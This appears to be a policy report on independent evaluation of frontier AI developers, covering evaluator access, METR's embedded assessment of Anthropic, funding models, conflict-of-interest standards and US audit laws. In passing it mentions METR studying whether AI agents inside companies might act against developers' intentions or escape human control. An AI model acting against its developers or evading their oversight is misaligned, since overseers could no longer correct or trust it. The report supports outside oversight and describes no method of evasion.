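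A company has good reason to guard its model's weights, because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. But an evaluator can study the weights without having a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest that the company keep the model on its own servers and run the evaluator's code there, so that only the results leave. Limiting the amount of output slows theft. If a model has a trillion weights of two bytes each, copying them all at one gigabyte a day would take more than five years.

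The drawback is that the company can see the evaluator's questions and could train its next model to answer them. The evaluator could save some questions for later, or both sides could use a computer that a third party runs.

A similar method works for training data. The evaluator submits addresses that the model has produced, and the company reports how often each appears in the data. She has to trust the company's search, but she can test it by including a few passages from a dataset the company has said it used. She could read payroll records in the company's office and take away only the lowest and median pay in each country.

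Contracts and internal rules govern how evaluators handle the information they need. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

These precautions cost money, and attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterward. A three-person university group would struggle to do the same.

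The Frontier Model Forum adds that some tests are hard to repeat outside a company. An evaluator may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and scoring rules, and infrastructure that the company can't share securely. Security is a fair reason to limit who studies a model's internals, but a poor reason to refuse an evaluator who wants to test for bias through an account, since she would have the same access as a customer.

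### How access widened in 2026

Access to unreleased models used to be rare, but in early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models in a pilot, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR could also read the models' raw "chains of thought", the reasoning they write out before answering. The pilot looked at whether AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

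The US government then sought early access for itself through President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. The order sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give federal agencies a model up to 30 days before its wider release. The framework covers models that reach classified thresholds for cybersecurity capability (Hecht, Barron and Teo, *AI: The Washington Report*, 2026). The order does not require a license or approval, so a company can decline to take part and still release its model.

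In September, several industry leaders, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, publicly called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to stronger independent assessment that month. It also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). A pledge to "partner" with evaluators does not settle what they can see and publish.

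The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of September 18 tried to settle those terms. It sets five minimum conditions for these "embedded" evaluators:

1. Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control.
2. Companies admit several organizations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, their findings and the terms of their access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company can redact only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and has limited time to do so.
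4. Companies don't retaliate, for instance with lawsuits, against evaluators who reach unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that would survive such a dispute.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. Companies can make exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

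The fifth condition goes far beyond a safe harbor. The second may matter just as much in practice, because if only one organization sees the evidence, nobody else can check its conclusions.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving METR "employee-like access". The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Sizov, 2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what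 was redacted.

These terms meet much of the fifth condition and part of the third. Anthropic has also started to meet the second by working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and by holding early talks with several others.

### What the public learned from METR's assessment

The first large test of this kind of access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

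METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Part of the evidence is public, including scores on Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks. These had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

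Because the range is so wide, the rest of the evidence matters a great deal, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it announced in October, which covered only narrow categories. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

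Anthropic said it was removing details that could speed up other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

How much the redaction matters depends on the kind of evidence. If Anthropic had hidden a single measurement, readers could reasonably trust METR to have copied it correctly. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its team was not unanimous about the conclusion. Another evaluator might have interpreted the same documents differently, and readers have no way to judge which interpretation is right.

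Even so, the public learned something that Anthropic's own publications had left out. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. METR read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under twofold and said the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded twofold. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes, as Anthropic did, that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which would have been hard to show with only the public report.

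The assessment also shows how uneven "deep" access can be. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists what Anthropic offered, according to METR's report: benchmark scores, figures on training and computing, forecasts and interviews. But METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. The information it got was probably more useful than model access for judging the speed of research, but METR would have learned little from it about whether those models give worse advice to people who write in dialect.

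One partial remedy for the redactions is to show the full evidence to a second group of evaluators, or to a public body that can demand it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena wouldn't necessarily make the evidence public, but it would let someone the company hadn't chosen check METR's interpretation of it.

### Is access enough?

Companies still choose whom to admit. Anthropic picked METR and could decline individual requests during the research assessment. Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank can't choose its regulator or remove the examiners. A company could favor evaluators who are unlikely to embarrass it, and evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

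METR's experience suggests that an evaluator can criticize a company publicly without losing access. In May 2026, METR published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly designed questions (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR more access afterward. But this is one company and one evaluator, and a company in worse trouble might react differently. The alternative to voluntary access is a law requiring outside audits, under which a company would no longer be free to refuse all evaluators.

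Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises another objection in its title. An evaluator can spend months in a company's offices without producing a result that anyone else can use. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief and lead author of the seven-dimension framework, made a similar point about Anthropic's announcement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A repeatable test for bias would require publishing the prompts and the scoring rule so that another laboratory could run it on the next model.

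Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that the science is ready for formal verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims about the subject are too vague to verify or disprove. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy useful safety methods, independent scientists could form their own views, and readers could tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one.

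The last of these benefits is the best available answer to the worry about handpicked evaluators, but it disappears if the company redacts the evidence. Six weeks after Cotra published her standard, METR's November assessment fell short of it because the company had redacted evidence.

Cotra's doubts about the science apply much less to energy and labor, since electricity meters and payrolls already record much of what an evaluator would need. Evaluating bias is closer to the problem she describes, especially when an evaluator tries to explain the bias from a model's internals. In that case, more access might produce more data that experts interpret differently.

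### Do these arrangements cover social impacts?

Very little of the new access is for studying social impacts. The June executive order concerns cybersecurity, and METR's work deals mainly with whether AI could escape control or speed up its own development. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on outside assessments covers severe harms and leaves out general tests of model performance, which would probably include comparisons between languages.

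The AI Evaluator Forum's letter is broader. It calls for evaluators with a range of expertise to examine serious incidents of real-world harm as well as companies' training and deployment practices. Its signatories include Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, and others known for work on discrimination. The letter also cites a mental-health evaluation by the research group Transluce as an early use of AEF-1, the Forum's standard terms for outside evaluators. Still, none of the letter's five conditions requires a company to admit anyone who studies bias, energy or labor. The signatories say that embedding should not replace wider access for independent researchers.

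Anthropic's talks with Hugging Face could change this, because Hugging Face employs Solaiman and helps host the coalition behind the survey of social-impact reporting. But by mid-October the talks were at an early stage, and Anthropic had not said what Hugging Face would evaluate.

Environmental impact would be the easiest addition. METR's researchers have already seen data on how much computing Anthropic uses for different kinds of training, and an energy evaluator would need many of the same records, plus the power use and location of the data centers. If Anthropic can show this information to one outsider under a confidentiality agreement, it can probably show it to another. Hecht and colleagues note that in June the House Science Committee voted 34 to 1 for a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology improve how data centers measure and report energy and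 water use. Better standards would help an energy evaluator, but they wouldn't give her access to a company's records.

The letter's exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and third parties can limit evaluations of bias and labor conditions. Records of how a hiring product treated real applicants may belong to the employers who use it, and they contain the applicants' personal details. The company could remove names and let the evaluator run calculations on the company's servers, but she might then need another way to identify the groups she wants to compare. Payroll records may belong to a contractor, which could refuse to share them. A developer could prevent that by signing contracts that give outside evaluators the right to check wages and interview workers without the contractor choosing whom they meet.

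## Who should pay for independent evaluation?

The best available evidence, from pollution audits in India, suggests that companies can safely fund evaluations of themselves if someone else chooses the evaluators, pays them from that money and checks their work. Outside evaluators of AI still depend mostly on donations, developers' fees, government budgets and free computing power. The funding programs and proposals with the clearest terms were written for catastrophic risks.

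### Who pays now

Developers pay for most of the evaluations in their system cards, because their own staff carry them out. Only about 166 of the 519 evaluations mapped in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* involved anyone else. Different developers use the same outside evaluators, some of which receive money from a developer they help evaluate. The outside evaluators' funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain.

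The mapping covers only what system cards cite and what funders disclose. It probably misses most of the academic papers that Reuel and colleagues collected, whose authors are more likely to rely on university salaries and research grants.

According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit Transluce received 6% of its 2025 revenue from OpenAI employees and 32% from Anthropic employees. These were unrestricted donations from the employees' personal holdings, and no developer gave money as a company. The donors can't dictate what Transluce tests, and Anthropic can't cancel the donations as it could a contract. But if those holdings are largely company shares, a damaging evaluation could lower their value and leave the donors with less to give.

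Other evaluators have different rules about accepting support from AI companies and their employees. METR is funded by donations and, according to its fundraising page, can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. That is stricter than the position its founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, which allowed such donations if they made up less than half of METR's funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. METR still accepts free model access and tokens from developers. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and discloses whether they did.

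Evaluators can also have a financial tie to the industry through their investments. Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, says on its *Support us* page that it invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. A bad result for one developer would hardly affect such a portfolio, but Epoch gains when the whole industry prospers. Transluce holds no shares in AI developers.

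### Six sources of money

| Source | Who chooses the evaluator | Who can withdraw the money | Would it fund social-impact work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | The donor | The donor, usually when a grant ends | If the donor cares about it |
| Fees from the evaluated company | The company | The company | Rarely, unless customers or the law demand it |
| Voluntary industry fund | The fund | Any member, by leaving | Only if the fund's rules include it |
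| Statutory levy | A fund administrator or regulator | The legislature | If the law reserves money for it |
| Government grants and institutes | A public agency | The government or legislature | Some subjects, depending on politics |
| Free computing credits | The provider, by approving applications | The provider | Tests of outputs, but not energy or labor |

Philanthropy can pay for work that no company wants, but the donor chooses the subjects. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, invited proposals on AI evaluation. It expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. One of its three areas was benchmarks for abilities relevant to global catastrophes, and a benchmark testing whether models perform worse in Swahili, for example, would have been a poor fit.

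Social-impact work can be much cheaper. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for one of them, a study of speech recognition by Sunbird AI in Uganda. The study used about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, which would cost $40 at two dollars per chip-hour. A South African team studying sentiment in local languages had no outside funding and used its institutions' hardware, some rented computing and volunteer annotators.

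Adan and colleagues rated these two projects the most independent of the twelve, partly because their definition of independence includes the ability to run and repeat tests. More usefully, they found that all twelve projects relied on temporary resources. If a grant ends in June, the evaluator can't test the model version released in September.

Computing credits are even less secure. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, depended on credits from five short-term sources, and its team had to apply for each separately. Another project, Uhura, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic with free credits from OpenAI. OpenAI was helping to pay for a test of its own product and had no published obligation to do so again.

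Evaluators could avoid this conflict fairly cheaply for a simple test. If a bias study sends 100,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, at $5 per million tokens, it costs $500, which a small grant can cover. Running the same study on ten models in 64 languages, the number of African languages AfroBench covered, would cost $320,000. Few university groups could refuse credits at that price. Funders who want independent comparisons across languages should pay for the computing themselves.

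### When the company pays

Developers' fees are the easiest money to raise, because developers are rich and already want some assessments. But a company that hires its own evaluator can look for a lenient one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Investors trusted ratings that no longer reflected the risk.

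The conflict of interest is worse when an evaluator has other business with the company it evaluates. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would rule out significant side business of this kind.

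Transluce would accept payment for an evaluation, though it had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. It would disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same. Disclosure warns readers that the evaluator has an incentive to favor the developer, but it doesn't remove that incentive. It also doesn't stop developers from choosing what they pay to have evaluated. A developer that has stopped publishing its energy use, for example, is unlikely to hire someone to measure it.

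Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading developers pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For spending of $19 billion to $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they say is similar to the audit fees of large American companies. Assessors would rotate so that none worked with the same developer for too long.

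The fund breaks the link between a particular company and its assessor, but it is voluntary, so a company that dislikes a finding could stop paying. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, shows that even a careful legal structure doesn't solve this problem. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust meant to support the board for six years. Meta can't take that money back, but the board depends on Meta for further funding. Koivula and Tlaie's plan also focuses on systemic risks and national security, so its assessors might never look at bias or labor.

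### When the government pays

Public money removes the company's control over funding. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* distinguishes three ways to spend it. A government can develop evaluations itself, work with contractors, or give grants to outside organizations. Grants give evaluators the most freedom to choose their methods, provided officials don't specify the results they want or end the program over a result they dislike.

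The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes "societal impacts" among its testing priorities, such as whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. Outsiders have reason to study these effects on people, but AISI's examples don't include energy use or the pay of data labelers.

The US Commerce Department houses the nominally independent Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the center's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. An evaluator who answers to politicians can have a conflict of interest too, though the request doesn't prove that anyone changed a test result. Bias research would be especially exposed to political pressure, since the same administration wanted references to diversity and misinformation removed from federal guidance on AI risk.

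A publicly funded institute can also lack the means to run its own tests. Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing. In a 2025 international exercise, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks about fraud and phishing, while the institutes leading the exercise ran them and supplied the scoring tools. Automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Canada, a much richer country, has no documented role in running the models either, so lack of money can't be the whole explanation.

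### The experiment in Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a field experiment that tested what happens when the audited company no longer controls the auditor's pay. The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting industrial plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution and sent the results to the state regulator.

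The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random selection of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a standard, and the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked in both groups were more truthful under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors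 with honest ones.

This is strong evidence against letting companies hire their own auditors, but it doesn't show which part of the remedy mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A legislature that adopted only central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

The analogy also works better for some social impacts than for others. A technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the result with a legal limit. An inspector could similarly check a developer's electricity meters or a contractor's payroll. But there is no agreed way to measure bias, so two honest evaluators might choose different prompts and reach different results. A bonus for matching the back-check could then encourage evaluators to imitate the checker. For bias, it would be safer for the checker to repeat the original evaluator's prompts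 and scoring to catch errors or fabrication, and to pay separately for a second study with different methods.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of interchangeable auditors, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a field with a small number of specialized private evaluators and a few government agencies. A fund can't sensibly assign a biosecurity group at random to study wages in Kenya, but it could choose at random among several groups qualified to test for bias. Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator who could punish them for breaking pollution limits, while no comparable limits exist for most of AI's social impacts. Better reports might therefore change developers' behavior less than they changed the plants' behavior.

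### A compulsory levy

Kalkar and colleagues propose a system for AI similar to Gujarat's. A law would require companies to pay into a fund in advance, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. Frontier developers would pay first, and companies that use AI in their own products would join later. Fees would depend on the expected amount of work, with a sliding scale for smaller firms. A separate body would decide who qualifies as an evaluator, a question that arises with any compulsory audit.

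Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan for the assessment. The administrator would compare prices only among plans that were technically good enough. If several evaluators qualified, the administrator could rotate the work among them. The company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

The fund would pay evaluators at milestones, such as finishing data collection and delivering the final assessment. They would get nothing extra for a favorable result, or for finding more failures, because a bonus for each failure would encourage them to count trivial ones. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeat evaluations, which could work like Gujarat's back-checks. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block the use of this reserve.

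The American precedents in the proposal support only half of it, by showing that a law can make an industry pay for its own oversight. Public companies pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees their auditors, but they hire the auditors themselves. Drug companies pay fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials, but they run the trials. The closest precedent for the other half is in Britain, where the Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay.

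A levy would fund evaluations of social impacts only if the law required it. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover everyday risks as well as catastrophic ones, and to examine AI products where people use them. But they would tie each evaluation to a particular service, such as a tutoring product, so a study comparing bias across ten foundation models would fit better in the part of their fund set aside for shared methods and new evaluators.

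The sums needn't be large by the industry's standards. If five developers each spent $40 billion a year on AI and paid 0.05% of that into the fund, it would receive $100 million a year. A tenth of that would pay for fifty social-impact studies at $200,000 each. If the law reserved that tenth for such studies, the administrator couldn't spend the whole fund on the catastrophic risk that most worried officials that year.

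Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for Humane Intelligence, which could compete for money from such a fund. Their proposal addresses such conflicts by barring companies and would-be evaluators from governing the fund or voting on awards. The remaining weakness is that the legislature could cut or abolish the levy, though that is harder and more public than a company declining to renew a contract.

### What AEF-1 requires

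An evaluator that takes no money from the company can still lack the access or time to do a good job. The AI Evaluator Forum addressed both problems in AEF-1, its standard of minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard came out on December 4, 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

The standard's main requirements concern four things:

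- **Access.** Evaluators need at least the ability to send the model whatever queries they choose, and ideally access to its internals.
- **Resources.** They need enough computing to explore and repeat tests, and enough time to do so thoroughly.
- **Autonomy.** They decide the scope and methods, and how to present the results.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The company that provides the system can't control the evaluator's organization or finances. Evaluators must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose conflicts relevant to each evaluation.

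Evaluators must explain their methods and results well enough for readers to interpret them. SecureBio says it asks developers for an unreleased model in nearly the form that customers will get, and also for a version without safety filters. Developers see its public report in advance and can mark confidential business information for removal, but they can't remove a result because it is unfavorable. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in the report.

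Evaluators can accept fees under AEF-1. Its main financial test is whether the company has control, and SecureBio follows the standard while taking payments that cover its costs. The standard also applies beyond catastrophic risks. A university group that tests a chatbot for bias through a paid account could meet many of its conditions without negotiating with the developer.

A standard such as AEF-1 can help funders decide what to pay for, but it doesn't provide the money. Of the eight African projects that involved an African evaluator and to which the standard could be applied, none documented all of its minimum conditions. Adan and colleagues add that few academic evaluations anywhere would, so this shouldn't count against the quality of the research. The two projects closest to meeting the standard were short of money, while others depended on providers or on institutions abroad.

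### Are the conflict rules strict enough?

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies ties between the AI industry and academic research, thinks the Forum's members only appear independent. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces how the Forum's twelve member organizations are connected to AI companies and to charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks whether people would trust an evaluator with a similar history to assess oil companies.

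Bak-Coleman's test, taken from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, is whether a reasonable outsider would trust an assessment materially less after learning about the ties. It is a good test for a particular evaluation, but a map of connections isn't enough to apply it, because a board member's old job and a large donation both appear on it as the same kind of line. Bak-Coleman also says that a few of the members are exceptions to the pattern.

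People involved in the Forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to its AEF-1 standard. In a second post on December 3, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looked for loopholes in the standard. The most obvious is in a checklist question about whether staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, has just finished consulting for it, or is negotiating for a job there can answer no. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about the previous 48 months.

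One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic's research was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist still recorded "No". METR's own report disclosed the talks, so the case is better evidence of a defect in the checklist than of concealment. Disclosure may still be too weak a remedy, because a person hoping to join a company has a reason not to offend it.

A second loophole is that AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling its evaluator, but doesn't expressly bar that company's rivals from doing so. OpenAI named the company Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still owns that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

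He also objects that the standard lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies, is too lenient about family and friends, and can't deal with an evaluator's hope of being invited back. The Forum could close some of these gaps with a few sentences. It could ask about the past four years, treat job talks as grounds for recusal, and apply its ban on control to competitors. Transluce already goes further than checking for simultaneous employment. It recuses anyone with a significant financial interest in the developer, including one held through a spouse or dependent. Anthropic likewise says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

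Evaluators chosen by the company will hope to be invited back, even with better forms. To remove that hope, someone other than the company has to choose the evaluator, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

Social ties are the hardest to regulate. METR has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards that apply to accountants. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports the usual reply from AI companies and safety officials: the research community has always been small, and people from frontier companies are well suited to evaluate their models.

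That reply has some force for questions about a model's internals or a company's research methods, where few outsiders have the skills. It is much weaker for social impacts, because an economist, a labor inspector or a linguist who speaks Swahili doesn't need to have worked at OpenAI to evaluate them. Funders could apply strict rules about past employment to this work without excluding many of the best candidates.

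### Political attacks on evaluators

Curi reports that in September 2026 some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics singled out METR, which had helped investigate an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended, and METR said it takes no funding from frontier developers.

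The timing rebuts the charge that Christiano was on the board during the investigation, but it doesn't show whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the position. Bak-Coleman wants evaluators to answer questions of this kind.

Other attacks were about ideology. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) describes a campaign by administration officials against effective altruism, many of whose followers work on AI safety. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism." The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) criticized METR for its chief executive's past support for open borders and for working with the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its funding from the federal government.

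None of this identifies an error in METR's work. An evaluator's opinion about immigration has no evident bearing on a measurement of how fast AI research is moving, and RAND's government funding isn't a tie to an AI company. A job offer or a large donation from a developer's employees deserves more attention, because the evaluator could gain or lose from the result.

Still, these attacks could affect who gets paid. The Foundation for Freedom Online compares AI safety evaluators with disinformation researchers, whom it accuses of helping to censor social media. Testing models for hate speech or bias resembles disinformation research much more than METR's work does, so the people who do it are easier targets. A laboratory that studies bias on a single government grant could lose all its funding after an election. If it also had a foundation grant and levy-funded work, it could finish its study.

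## Should audits be compulsory, and who would approve the auditors?

Compulsory audits make the most sense where an auditor can compare a company's claims with records, as with energy use or data labelers' pay, and where a public body approves the auditors and reviews their work. No American state yet both requires AI audits and approves the auditors. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an auditor every year, but no agency will approve the auditors. California will approve AI assessors, but developers don't have to hire one. New York City has enforced a bias-audit law for hiring software since 2023, but few employers publish audits.

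### What an audit adds

A required disclosure can still be wrong, and most readers have no way to check it. Voluntary access lets an outsider check, but only if the developer agrees. A developer can't refuse a compulsory audit, which ends in a formal finding.

Suppose a company reports in a system card that its chatbot answers 88% of health questions correctly in Swahili. An auditor with the internal test records might find that the company ran the test five times and published the best score, or that it tested a larger model than the one it sells. A researcher with an ordinary account could find that the score was too high, but probably couldn't determine why.

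Singer and colleagues point out that governments that regulate AI early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait leave people exposed to serious risks. Verifying companies' claims now would give legislators better evidence, which could also improve later laws.

An audit covers only what its criteria specify. An auditor who checks a company's energy figures, for example, won't notice that its chatbot gives teenagers bad advice. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) accepts that specific criteria can make companies act, but advises policymakers not to pursue them at the expense of broader inquiry.

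### Illinois's annual audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The law goes further than the California and New York laws because it requires an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires companies that exceed the computing and revenue thresholds in California's SB 53 to hire an auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

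The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the act's rules on managing catastrophic risk. The company must publish a framework covering ten topics, follow it, and issue a transparency report with each new model. Because the company writes the framework, it also writes many of the criteria for its own audit. If the company commits in its framework to a biological-weapons test before every release, and the auditor finds from the records that one test was finished a week late, the auditor should report a deviation, but if the company commits only to "consider" such a test, the auditor may have nothing to report.

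The company chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the payment depend on the result. Neither side can have a financial interest in the other, though the act doesn't specify whether a consulting contract counts as one. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier-model safety.

Auditors can see all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require them to read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict their note-taking. Their report must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess its internal controls. It must also describe the auditors' methods and conflicts of interest.

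Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a copy of the report, from which it can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act gives them no clear right to the full report. This is a serious weakness because officials can't check the redactions.

The Illinois General Assembly set a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation, such as failing to have an audit, and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. If a federal law imposes equivalent duties, including independent audits, the state can let companies comply with that law instead.

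Like SB 53, the act barely covers social impacts. A legislature could keep the procedure but change the criteria, for instance by having the auditor compare published energy figures with electricity bills.

### Other American measures

Most of the other state measures set up a way to approve assessors but don't require companies to use them. The table is based mainly on an October 2026 overview by Kalkar and colleagues.

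| Measure | Status | Must companies undergo assessment? | Who would approve assessors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yes, every year | Nobody |
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Government Operations Agency |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted September 2026 | No | Same agency, through a registry |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | No | Department of Consumer Protection, for up to five organizations |
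| Virginia HB 797 | Enacted April 2026 | No, it orders a study | Undecided |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | No | Attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits every six months | A Commerce Department center |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, every six months | Commerce Department |

Illinois's law and both federal proposals deal with catastrophic risks. Connecticut's pilot could address more social impacts, because it covers AI systems and lets the state decide which risks and harms to include. Ohio's bill would let each licensed organization choose the risks it assesses.

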